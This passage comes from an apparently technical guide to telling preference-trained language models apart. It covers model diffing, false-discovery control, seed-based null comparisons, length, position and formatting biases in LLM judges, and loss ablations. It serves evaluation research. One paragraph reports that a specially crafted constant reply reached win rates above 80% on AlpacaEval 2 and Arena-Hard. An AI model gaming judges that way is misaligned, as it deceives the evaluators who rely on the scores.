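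BehaviorBox suits a pair of models when the evaluator can access their probabilities and suspects that their responses are too similar for other methods to tell apart. It can detect changes in probability that greedy decoding hides. An evaluator could apply it to the models' responses instead of web text, although the study didn't test this. Getting enough text would be an obstacle, since 1,000 prompts with two 300-word responses each provide only 600,000 words.

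### Lists of differences and autoencoder features

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two ways of describing how models' responses differ. Both start with one response from each model to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

The method based on a language model (LLM) adapts VibeCheck, but reads all 1,000 prompts:

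1. Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two responses to each prompt.
2. A program hides the model names and groups similar differences, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" land in the same cluster.
3. Gemini summarises each cluster as one hypothesis.
4. The program assigns the hypothesis to whichever model most of the listed differences named. If that model accounts for less than 65% of them, it drops the cluster.

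The other method comes from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Llama 3.3 70B processes every prompt and response, and a sparse autoencoder turns its internal activations into features. The program selects the features that are active in many more of one model's responses than the other's, and Gemini turns them into 40 hypotheses.

A judge then tests every hypothesis on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, the judge decides which response shows the trait more strongly, or that neither does, without knowing which model the hypothesis names. Kempf and colleagues use five criteria:

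- **Frequency** is the share of prompts on which the judge chooses one of the two responses.
- **Accuracy** is the share of those choices that match the model named in the hypothesis. Guessing gives 50%.
- **Interestingness** is a rating from 1 to 5 of how much the difference would matter if it were real.
- **Abstraction** is a rating from 1 for single words or symbols to 5 for general behaviour.
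- **Acceptance rate** is the share of hypotheses that the judge confirms on the prompts that suggested them.

Earlier work combined frequency $f$ and accuracy into one score, $f\,(2\,\text{acc}-1)$. A trait that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as a trait that appears on every prompt with 55% accuracy. VibeCheck's separability score also fails to distinguish these two traits, because it is the same quantity apart from its sign.

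The study tested the methods on three pairs of models. One was Qwen 2.5 7B and a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, one was Gemma 2 9B and a version fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman, and one was two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. These are some of the hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Method | Accuracy (%) | Frequency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives harmful advice | LLM | 100 | 3.4 |
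| Fine-tuned Qwen gives much shorter responses | LLM | 94.2 | 82.6 |
| New Gemini uses tables | LLM | 96.5 | 11.4 |
| New Gemini uses table symbols | Autoencoder | 95.7 | 9.2 |
| New Gemini uses clear headings and sections | LLM | 70.0 | 87.4 |

Overall, the two methods had similar accuracy, frequency and interestingness. The LLM's hypotheses were more abstract (3.8 to 4.3 on average, compared with 2.4 to 3.5) and usually had a higher acceptance rate. Only the LLM method detected that the fine-tuned Qwen wrote far less, at 68 tokens per response compared with 496.

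The Gemini pair is the most useful guide for comparing two losses because the differences were subtle. On that pair, average accuracy was 63% for the LLM method and 72% for the autoencoder, whereas both exceeded 87% on the other pairs. For closely related models, the autoencoder is therefore a good choice for finding small habits of wording and formatting. The LLM method is better for behaviour that involves a whole response, such as length or tone. The evaluator should also count the trait directly where possible. Kempf and colleagues counted tables with a program and found them in 0.7% of the old Gemini's responses and 13.9% of the new one's.

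They also tried comparing probabilities token by token. Both models process the same response, and the program finds the positions where their predictions differ most relative to their uncertainty. Each model then continues the text 20 times from that point. In one mathematics answer, the new Gemini always put an equation on its own line and the old one always placed it within the text. Most of the differences were like this. The technique is easy to apply to two models with the same starting point, because they divide text into the same tokens. However, it is unlikely to reveal a difference in reasoning or accuracy.

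Neither method detected Gemma's tendency to respond as if the user were a woman. This tendency did appear when the researchers asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to reveal it, and even on those, under 7% of responses from either model were written as if for a woman. Finding no difference may therefore mean that the prompts were unsuitable. Someone comparing DPO with SimPO on safety, for example, needs prompts that a model might refuse.

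### Applications to preference-trained models in 2026

None of those pairs isolates the effect of a preference loss. The closest comparison from 2026 is *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, by Sinha, Garg and colleagues. They trained three small models with six algorithms: PPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO, KTO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Five of the six trained versions of Qwen3 4B averaged between 7.28 and 7.39 out of 10 on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, compared with 7.35 for the starting model.

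The researchers then examined the models' internal activations. In one test, they trained a simple classifier on these activations to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. KTO and GRPO made the two easier to separate, PPO and SimPO had little effect, and DPO and ORPO made them harder to separate on Llama and Qwen. Models with nearly equal scores had therefore changed in different ways internally. These results don't show what a user would notice. The algorithms also used different versions of the preference data, so the loss may not explain all of the change.

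ORPO averaged 5.41 on Qwen and 2.12 on Llama. In Li's study, ORPO had the highest average of 20 variants on school mathematics, so a problem with the settings or the training run could plausibly explain these low scores. Reading ten responses would probably reveal more about this failure than any automatic method.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) looks for unexpected behaviour introduced by OLMo 2's DPO training. The method computes a difference in internal activations for each test prompt and each preference pair, then clusters the prompts and pairs by how similar these differences are. A person inspects the clusters. This inspection revealed several behaviours, including harmful ones, that nobody had specified in advance. The method suits an evaluator who has the model's weights and preference data and wants to know which pairs to examine next.

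### Testing many hypotheses at once

An automatic method can produce 40 hypotheses, and some will look convincing by luck. VibeCheck's threshold of 0.05 offers limited protection. Suppose a trait has no real connection to either model and the judges give a score of 0 on half the prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the separability score will pass the threshold about 2.5% of the time. With 218, the number of training prompts in the mathematics comparison, it will pass about 30% of the time. Clusters can also pass the 65% rule by luck. If a cluster contains ten listed differences and each is equally likely to be attributed to either model, the cluster passes 34% of the time.

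*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) criticises VibeCheck for lacking rigorous statistical validation. The paper's method first groups prompts by topic. Within each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and proposes one hypothesis. Another model then scores new responses from 0 to 100 on how well they fit the hypothesis, without being told which model wrote them. A statistical test checks whether one model's responses tend to score higher.

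To account for the number of tests, they use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q.$$

The procedure accepts that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. With $q=0.05$, no more than about 5% of the accepted hypotheses should be false on average. With 40 hypotheses, the tenth-smallest p-value can be as high as 1.25%, whereas the Bonferroni correction requires every accepted hypothesis to have a p-value below 0.125%. The procedure therefore keeps more real differences but also a few false ones, which is often reasonable when the next step is to read examples.

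Pope and colleagues tested the method on pairs of identical models, one of which had an extra instruction to adopt a persona. It recovered all 36 personas in each of four runs. They measured how well the hypotheses separated the models with AUC, the probability that a response from the model with the trait scores above one from the other model. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.94 for personas, but smaller changes were harder to detect:

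| Change to the model | Hypotheses confirmed, out of 135 | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 0.74 |
| Editing stored facts | 41 | 0.63 |

These results come from one of their three prompt sets. For fact editing, the number of confirmed hypotheses varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 12). The researchers report that the method avoided false differences when a change had no effect on the test prompts.

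This approach suits two models trained with different losses because it tests each hypothesis within one topic and then on others, which shows whether a difference is specific to that topic or general. As a further safeguard, *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses a separate verifier model, which is given the hypothesis but not told how it arose, and writes new test cases that could confirm or disprove it. This helps when the behaviour is rare. For example, if the hypothesis is that model A adds warnings to medical answers, the verifier can write 100 medical questions instead of relying on the few in a general set.

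### The null comparison

These tests account for chance in the choice of prompts but not in training, because a difference between two seeds can persist on any number of new prompts. Anyone who wants to attribute a difference to the algorithm should therefore run the whole method on two seeds of the same algorithm, with the same prompts, judge and thresholds. Any difference found in this null comparison can't be due to the algorithm.

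Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) show in *VERBA* how convincing a description of the differences between two models can be when both were trained with the same method. They compared simple classifiers for tabular data. They gave a language model the inputs and both classifiers' outputs, and it described how the classifiers differed. A second model used the description and one classifier's outputs to predict the other's.

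In one experiment, both classifiers were of the same type, but the researchers had reversed the sign of a quarter of the values in one column of the second classifier's training data. They report that the descriptions remained accurate and coherent "despite the absence of systematic model differences". On inputs where two logistic regression models disagreed, Claude's description led to the right prediction 88% of the time. The classifiers did differ because their training data did, so this wasn't a true null comparison. But a reader can't tell from a fluent, accurate description whether the algorithm, the data or the seed caused the difference.

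VERBA's main results also need to be compared with a baseline. For decision trees that disagreed on 20% to 25% of inputs, the descriptions gave up to 80% overall accuracy. Copying the first tree's output would correctly predict the second tree's output 75% to 80% of the time.

For preference algorithms, the evaluator can score each hypothesis on several pairs of runs. The score here is the share of 1,000 new prompts on which the first model shows the trait more strongly, minus the share on which the second does (invented figures):

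| Hypothesis | A1 against B1 | A2 against B2 | A3 against B3 | A1 against A2 | B1 against B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses more headings | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Adds more unrequested warnings | 0.14 | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.13 | −0.05 |

In run names such as A1 and B1, the letter is the algorithm and the number is the seed. If the evaluator had trained only A1 and B1, both hypotheses would have passed a test on new prompts. The other runs show that the extra warnings occur only in A1, while the headings appear with every seed.

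Each algorithm needs at least three runs. If the choice of algorithm had no effect on headings, every A run would still use more headings than every B run by chance 1 time in 20. With four runs of each, this falls to 1 in 70. The evaluator also has to confirm that different seeds produced different runs, because a null comparison between two identical runs would make the method look more reliable than it is.

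A check that takes less work is to compare two sets of sampled responses from a single model. Every hypothesis this produces is false, so it directly tests the language models used to find differences. This test is needed because VibeCheck instructs the model in later rounds to list as many differences as possible, and a model can usually find something to list. If two sets from one model yield 12 confirmed hypotheses and comparing A with B yields 14, the evaluator has learned almost nothing about the algorithms.

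## Checking whether a win comes from length, format or the judge

If two models differ in some trait with every seed, such as the extra headings in the last example, that trait may also explain why A wins. A's responses aren't necessarily better, because the judge may favour headings regardless of quality. Length, response order and the rule for extracting answers can also give a model a lead when its responses are no better. An evaluator can test most of these explanations on saved responses, without retraining the models.

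### The regression behind length-controlled win rates

Preference training often makes responses longer, and many judges prefer longer responses. (Why some losses have this effect, for example because they don't normalise for length, is a separate question.) Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what a model's win rate would be if its responses were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts on model $m$ and baseline $b$:

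$$\log\frac{P(m\text{ wins})}{P(b\text{ wins})}=(\theta_m-\theta_b)+\phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x.$$

The first term is the general difference between the two models. In the second, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two responses and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference. The tanh function levels off, so once the difference in length is large, increasing it further has little effect. The third term accounts for the difficulty of prompt $x$, which the researchers estimate from every model on the leaderboard. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero, convert the result to a probability for each prompt and average the probabilities.

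Suppose, for illustration, that two models are equally good at equal length and $\phi$ is 0.8. When the first model's response is one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and that model wins 65% of the time. When its response is three standard deviations longer, it wins 69% of the time. Without the length term, its win rate is 50%.

Length control removes much of the benefit of being wordy. When GPT-4 Turbo was told to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate against its own normal responses ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Length control also raised the rank correlation with human votes in Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. It can also reverse a comparison. A Mistral model trained with KTO, whose responses were 1.8 times as long as Claude 3 Opus's, had a higher raw win rate (33.2% against 29.0%)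 but a lower length-controlled one (29.7% against 40.4%).

The regression uses one $\phi$ for all of a model's prompts, although extra length may help an essay and spoil a one-line answer. If a model's responses are almost always longer than the baseline's, there are few prompts where the two responses are equally long, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the tanh curve.

The regression also assumes that a response's quality doesn't affect its length. Dubois and colleagues showed the problem by cutting GPT-4's responses to a few characters wherever they weren't much better than the baseline's. The resulting set of responses had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but a simple version of the regression attributed the losses to shortness and raised the win rate to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced this to 12.2%. A model that cuts its answers short on hard prompts could receive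 some of the same undeserved credit.

The correction is incomplete even without such tricks. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one DPO-trained model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the length instructions changed. That range is wider than most gaps between algorithms in the first section's table.

An evaluator who compares A and B directly can fit a simpler regression with only a constant $a$ and the length term, because one comparison per prompt isn't enough to estimate each prompt's difficulty. A's win rate at equal length is then $\sigma(a)$.

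### Matching responses by length

The alternative is to compare A and B only where their responses have similar lengths. Suppose A wins 58% of 1,000 comparisons with no ties (invented figures):

| Length of A's response relative to B's | Prompts | A's wins | A's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20% longer | 600 | 420 | 70 |
| Within 20% | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| More than 20% shorter | 200 | 60 | 30 |

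A's win rate is 50% in the matched band, and the average of its win rates in the two outer bands, weighted equally, is also 50%. The longer response wins 70% of the time whichever model wrote it, and A leads overall only because it writes the longer response three times as often. If A had won 58% in every band, length could not explain its lead.

Matching requires no assumption about the shape of the length effect, but it uses fewer prompts. The 95% interval for the matched band runs from 43% to 57%, which only just excludes the original 58%. With 50 prompts in the band, it would run from 36% to 64%, and the evaluator couldn't tell whether A's lead had disappeared. The matched prompts may also differ in kind from the rest. If most are short factual questions, A's 50% may be due to the kind of question rather than the length of the responses, so the evaluator should compare the mix of prompts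 across bands.

Dubois and colleagues tested a version of matching that averages two win rates, one from prompts where the model's response is longer than the baseline's and one from prompts where it is shorter. Its scores correlated slightly less well with Chatbot Arena than the regression's did (0.95 compared with 0.98), and the truncation trick raised them by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression. When two models' response lengths overlap well, running both methods takes little extra work, and a disagreement between them suggests that the regression's assumptions don't hold.

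Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, matched lengths without discarding prompts. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, in bands of 200 words up to 1,000, and the judge compared each response with the reference answer from its own band. They used this to check the gain from DPO on TÜLU 2, a family of open models whose responses became about 40% longer after DPO:

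| Model size | DPO's gain, standard reference (points) | DPO's gain, matched reference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.73 | 3.20 |
| 13B | 6.47 | 5.10 |
| 70B | 8.33 | 6.96 |

DPO's advantage shrinks but remains at every model size. With 805 prompts, a reduction of about 1.4 points at one size could be noise, but the reduction was similar at all three sizes. The share of the gain that length accounts for depends on whether the gain is measured in percentage points or log-odds. In percentage points, it is about a third at 7B and a sixth at 70B. In log-odds, which allow for the fact that the models without DPO also scored higher against the matched references, it is nearly half at 7B and a third at 70B.

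### When a longer answer says more

Both methods treat length as a nuisance, but a longer answer may be better because it contains more of what the user needs. Hu and colleagues tested this by changing GPT-4's responses. Repeating a response three times made it longer without adding information, and the repeated version lost to the original more often than it won. Responses that covered more of the subject won more often, so this judge did not favour responses for length alone.

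They also asked people to compare three styles of GPT-4 response with the standard AlpacaEval reference:

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human win rate (%) | Judge's raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

The raw win rate is closer to the human one in every row. This is consistent with the length-controlled rate correlating better with Chatbot Arena, because that correlation is about ranking many different models. A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if both responses had the same length, not how often people would choose its responses. People might prefer the longer response for good reasons.

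To separate useful detail from padding, an evaluator can have another model shorten A's response to the length of B's without removing any facts, then judge the pair again. If A still wins, its extra words weren't why it won. If A now loses, a reader should check whether the removed text answered part of the prompt. The evaluator can also pad B's response with sentences that add nothing and see whether the verdict changes.

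*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) ran both kinds of test on five judges. The first set paired each response with a padded version about 2.8 times as long, so the correct verdict was a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the shorter response had been cut off partway, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. Because the bias towards padding varies between judges, the evaluator has to measure it in the judge being used.

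The effect of length can also be small. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compares preference-trained models, and the longer response won 53.7% of the 149,290 comparisons implied by its judges' rankings. If A's response were longer on every prompt, a preference of that size would account for less than four points of A's win rate above 50%.

### Response order

Many judges favour one position, usually the first. To detect this, the evaluator has the judge compare every pair in both orders, as Wiliński and colleagues did, and counts the reversals. In an invented example with 1,000 prompts:

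| Judge's choice in the two orders | Prompts |
|---|---|
| A both times | 430 |
| B both times | 370 |
| The first response both times | 150 |
| The second response both times | 50 |

The verdict reverses on 200 prompts. The judge chooses the first response in both orders on 150 of these and the second on 50, so it favours the first position. A's win rate would have been 58% if its response had always come first and 48% if it had always come second. The average is 53%, which is also the win rate when each reversal counts as half a win.

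Randomising the order also gives about 53% on average and takes half as many judgements, but it doesn't make the verdict on any one prompt reliable. Anyone who plans to read individual cases should therefore use both orders. Some reversals may also be random, and running the judge twice on the *same* order shows how often its verdict changes without a swap.

Recent measurements of position bias conflict. Soumik found almost none, with scores of 0.04 or less for all five judges, but the test used pairs of identical responses, where a judge can declare a tie. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, used pairs of different responses and found that judges favour the first position, by amounts that vary with the language and the criterion. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, where judges ranked five responses at once, a response's chance of being ranked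 first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position (20% would be even). A low bias score on identical responses is therefore not enough reason to skip swapping the order of responses.

### Lists, headings and tone

Formatting can matter more than length. Soumik gave the judges pairs with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the preference for the formatted version was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people compared 30 of the pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the four judges with the strongest preference chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Thirty pairs is a small sample, but the gap between the people and most of these judges is large.

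Dubois and colleagues note that their regression can take in other suspected biases as extra terms. For a direct comparison of A and B, this might be

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})}=a+\phi_0\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{length}}}{s}\right)+\phi_1\Delta_{\text{lists}}+\phi_2\Delta_{\text{headings}}+\phi_3\Delta_{\text{bold}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is A's count minus B's. A program can count all of these features, and $\sigma(a)$ becomes A's win rate at equal length and equal formatting.

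Long responses tend to have more headings, so the regression may not separate the effect of length from the effect of headings. There is also little variation to estimate from if A uses headings on nearly every prompt and B almost never does. The evaluator can avoid both problems by removing the formatting marks from both responses and having the judge compare them again. If the lead disappears, it depended on formatting, because the words haven't changed. Formatting can still be a real advantage. For example, a comparison of five phones is easier to read as a table, so the evaluator should look at some of the reversed verdicts before calling them bias.

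Tone is harder to count, but an evaluator can test it by rewriting. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, altered all the Arena-Hard responses of a Llama 3 8B model trained with DPO and measured how far its score fell, with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

| Change to every response | Fall in score (%) |
|---|---|
| Blander, more repetitive wording | 8 |
| One important fact made false | 13 |
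| As short as possible | 63 |
| Sarcastic tone | 96 |

A judge that penalises sarcasm seven times as heavily as a false statement could easily score a polite model above an accurate one. The shortened responses are harder to interpret, because the rewriting model was instructed to keep every factual claim but may still have dropped useful explanation.

Feuer and colleagues also had four judges rate each response's style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, and give an overall score. Across the models, the correlation with the overall score averaged 0.999 for style and 0.88 for correctness. This doesn't prove that style determined the verdict, because the same judge gave all the ratings at once, and its overall preference for a response may raise every rating. The rewriting experiment is better evidence because it was meant to change only one property.

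### Other judges and people

A second judge can show whether a lead depends on the first judge's preferences. Dubois and colleagues ranked five models with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, and the order was the same each time, but the gaps changed. Claude 3 Opus led Mistral Large by 7.7 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 15.1 with Claude 3 Opus and 2.0 with Mistral Large. The five models differ a lot in quality. Two algorithms applied to the same starting model may be only two or three points apart, so a shift of this size could reverse their order.

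Mikhailov and colleagues collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages and compared them with the choices of 12 judges. Ten of the judges chose the longer response more often than people did. In 9 of 12 cases where a judge evaluated a model from its own family, it favoured that model more than people did. This family bias may largely cancel when A and B share a starting model, but it could matter if a model from the judge's family wrote or labelled the preference data for only one of them.

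Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. A majority vote of the five best judges had a macro-F1 of 48.9, slightly below the best single judge's 49.4. (Macro-F1 gives equal weight to verdicts for A, for B and for a tie.) If most judges favour long responses, their majority vote will too. The judges' explanations weren't a reliable guide either, since many fitted the verdict even when people disagreed with it.

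The comparison with people should therefore use the same prompts, drawn at random from all those on which the first judge had a clear preference. If the sample contained only A's wins, any disagreement would count against A. In an invented example with 200 such prompts:

| | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 80 | 20 |
| People prefer B | 40 | 60 |

The judge gives A a 60% win rate, while people give it 50%. The judge agrees with people on 80 of the 100 prompts where people prefer A but only 60 of the 100 where they prefer B, so its mistakes favour A. McNemar's statistic for these 20 and 40 disagreements is (40 − 20)²/(40 + 20), or 6.7 (p ≈ 0.01). If the judge had agreed with people on 70 prompts in each group, it would have made the same number of mistakes but given A a 50% win rate.

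A judge that makes unbiased mistakes pulls win rates towards 50%. If people prefer A on 60% of prompts and the judge is right 70% of the time, whichever output people prefer, A's measured win rate is 54%. A small lead under a poor judge can therefore reflect a larger lead with people. The disagreement between the reward model and GPT-4 over DPO and P3O could be examined in the same way, by comparing each one's choices with people's preferences.

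In *PRIMEAPE*, human readers preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another in 10.2% of the comparisons. An overall preference mixes accuracy with style, so an evaluator who wants to claim that A is more accurate should ask about accuracy separately and give the readers reference material.

A high win rate alone doesn't prove that a model answered the questions, so it is necessary to read some responses. In an extreme case, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that one constant reply, unrelated to any of the prompts, could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and 83.0% on Arena-Hard. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 76.9%, and length control raised the score because the reply was short. The reply had to be specially crafted, as ordinary constant replies that praised themselves won less than 1%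 of the time. Normal preference training is unlikely to produce such a text by accident.

### Answer extraction

On tasks with checkable answers, the program that extracts the answer can create a false lead in a similar way. Strict and flexible matching changed the order of the algorithms in the OXRL study. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, found the same problem while testing AuditKIT, their evaluation library. Three ready-made models labelled 100 texts as positive or negative. The researchers first compared each whole response with the correct label, then added a rule that extracted the label from the response:

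| Model | Accuracy without extraction (%) | Accuracy with extraction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 | 93 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 90 | 96 |
| Llama 2 13B | 58 | 91 |

The responses were the same both times, but Qwen overtook Llama 3.1, and most of Llama 2's apparent weakness disappeared. These models weren't trained from one starting model with different preference algorithms, but two losses could easily produce the same kind of difference if training with one of them leads the model to add a sentence around its answer.

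Arora and colleagues hadn't kept the score for each text, so they couldn't run a paired test such as McNemar's. Tests on the totals found no significant differences after extraction. The missing scores probably wouldn't have changed that conclusion, because the largest gap is only five texts. The strongest possible evidence for Qwen would be five texts that only Qwen got right and none that only Llama 2 got right, which gives p = 0.06 in an exact two-sided sign test. With 1,000 texts and the same percentages, a paired test could have been decisive, and saving one mark per text would have taken almost no effort.

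### The order of the checks

The first two checks below can change the verdicts that the later ones use, so they come first. The last check is the most expensive, and the earlier results are useful for deciding what to ask people.

| Check | If A still leads | If the lead disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For checkable answers, score the saved responses with a second extraction rule | A gives more correct answers under both rules | The lead depends on the scoring rule |
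| 2. Judge every pair in both orders | The judge prefers A regardless of order | The lead came from response order |
| 3. Control for length by regression and by matching | The judge prefers A at equal length | A wins by writing more, which may or may not be useful |
| 4. Control for formatting, then remove it and judge again | The judge prefers A's wording or content | The judge prefers A's formatting |
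| 5. Use a judge from an unrelated model family | The preference isn't peculiar to one judge | Only the first judge prefers A |
| 6. Ask people about a random sample of the same prompts | People also prefer A on this kind of prompt | The judges' preference doesn't carry over to people |

The evaluator should choose the length bands and formatting features before seeing the results, because if they try enough combinations, one will probably remove any modest lead. A lead can also lose statistical significance without disappearing. If A's win rate falls from 58% to 53% at equal length, with a 95% interval from 49% to 57%, the data are compatible with either a real advantage for A or none. The next step is to collect more prompts on which the two models write responses of similar length.

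## Tracing a difference back to the loss function

If A's lead survives these checks and appears with every seed, the evaluator can credit it to the algorithm. But an algorithm combines several choices. Unlike DPO, SimPO has no reference model, divides by length and adds a margin. To find out which choice matters, the evaluator must work out what each one should do to the outputs and then change one at a time.

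### Prediction and ablation

1. Write out both losses and list the terms that differ.
2. For one term, derive which responses it should make more or less likely and on which prompts. Also name some prompts where it should make no difference.
3. Check the prediction on prompts that didn't suggest it.
4. Train A again with only that term changed, using several seeds. This is an ablation.
5. Add the term to B and see whether the pattern appears there too.

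Suppose A's responses exceed a stated length limit on 12% of prompts and B's on 4% (invented figures), and the suspected cause is a term that appears in A's loss but not in B's. If removing the term lowers A's rate to 5% and adding it to B raises B's rate to 11%, the term explains most of the difference. If A's rate stays at 12% without the term, the explanation is wrong. If removing the term lowers A's rate but adding it to B changes nothing, the term has this effect only in combination with something else in A.

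The evaluator has to retune after changing a term in the loss. For example, removing the division by length from SimPO makes the reward of a 200-token response 200 times as large, so the old $\beta$ is no longer suitable. As before, the comparison should use checkpoints with similar KL divergence.

Ablations of several components can be misleading if the components interact. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) combines improvements from several DPO variants in one framework. In an invented example, plain DPO wins 30% of comparisons, DPO with a margin 31%, DPO with length normalisation 36%, and DPO with both 42%. Adding the margin to plain DPO gains one point, but removing it from the full method loses six. The margin's effect depends on whether length normalisation is present, so a paper should report all four results. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences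 Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, note that such modular studies mostly consider only losses that depend on the difference between two scores.

### Probability that moves to unseen responses

The DPO loss compares two responses and sets no direct limit on any third. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, demonstrate the consequences with one prompt and three possible responses. The data contain a single pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$:

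| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If $a$ and $b$ are the policy's probabilities for $y_1$ and $y_2$, the loss is

$$\log\left(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\right).$$

The DPO loss reaches its minimum when $b=0$, even if $a$ is only 0.1. The DPO policy in the table therefore minimises the loss, although it usually produces a response that the reference model never produces. PPO can't arrive at this policy because the KL penalty would be infinite.

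The example proves that a bad policy can minimise the loss, but not that training would reach it. Suppose the model could adjust a separate score (logit) for each response. DPO would raise the score of $y_1$, lower that of $y_2$ by the same amount and leave $y_3$ alone. Starting from probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, moving the first two scores by 2 gives 97.7%, 1.8% and 0.5%. With separate scores, training on this pair could never make $y_1$ less likely. The fall in its probability in the table requires responses that share weights, as they do in a language model.

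Xu and colleagues tested a small neural network on eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO learned the best policy. This fits the theory, but PPO has two advantages here, since it penalises divergence on fresh responses and also scores them with a reward model. Adding only a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled responses to DPO would separate the two effects. If DPO then stopped favouring responses outside the data, the cause would be the missing penalty. If it stopped only once the fresh responses also had preference labels, the missing feedback would be the cause.

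### Chosen responses that become less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the loss improves but the chosen responses become less likely on average. They trained models on one prompt at a time, with a statement to agree or disagree with and single-token answers. These results are averages over ten prompts, with the chosen token's probability at the start and after its largest fall:

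| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes", "Yes" after a space |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No" |

The probability of the chosen response falls most in the third row, but this is harmless because the probability went to other ways of writing "yes". In the first row, the model learned to prefer "No" to "Never" but also became more likely to answer "Yes". An evaluator who tracked only the probability of the chosen response would wrongly judge the third row to be worse than the first.

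Shared weights can explain the first row. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by comparing the embedding with that token's own list of numbers. Suppose training can only move the embedding along one scale, where "Yes" is at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. To favour "No" over "Never", training has to move the embedding in the positive direction, which also favours "Yes". A move of 2 lowers the probability of "No" from 85% to 24% and "Never" from 10% to 0.4%, while raising "Yes" from 5% to 76%. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss still improves from 0.69 to 0.60.

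Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to several training examples or several tokens per response, or to the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues produced it with one training example and one-token responses, and also without SFT, so none of these factors is necessary, although they might still make displacement worse. Replacing DPO with IPO didn't remove it, so the cause isn't specific to DPO's logistic function.

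For longer responses, they measure the similarity of a pair with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses,

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2.$$

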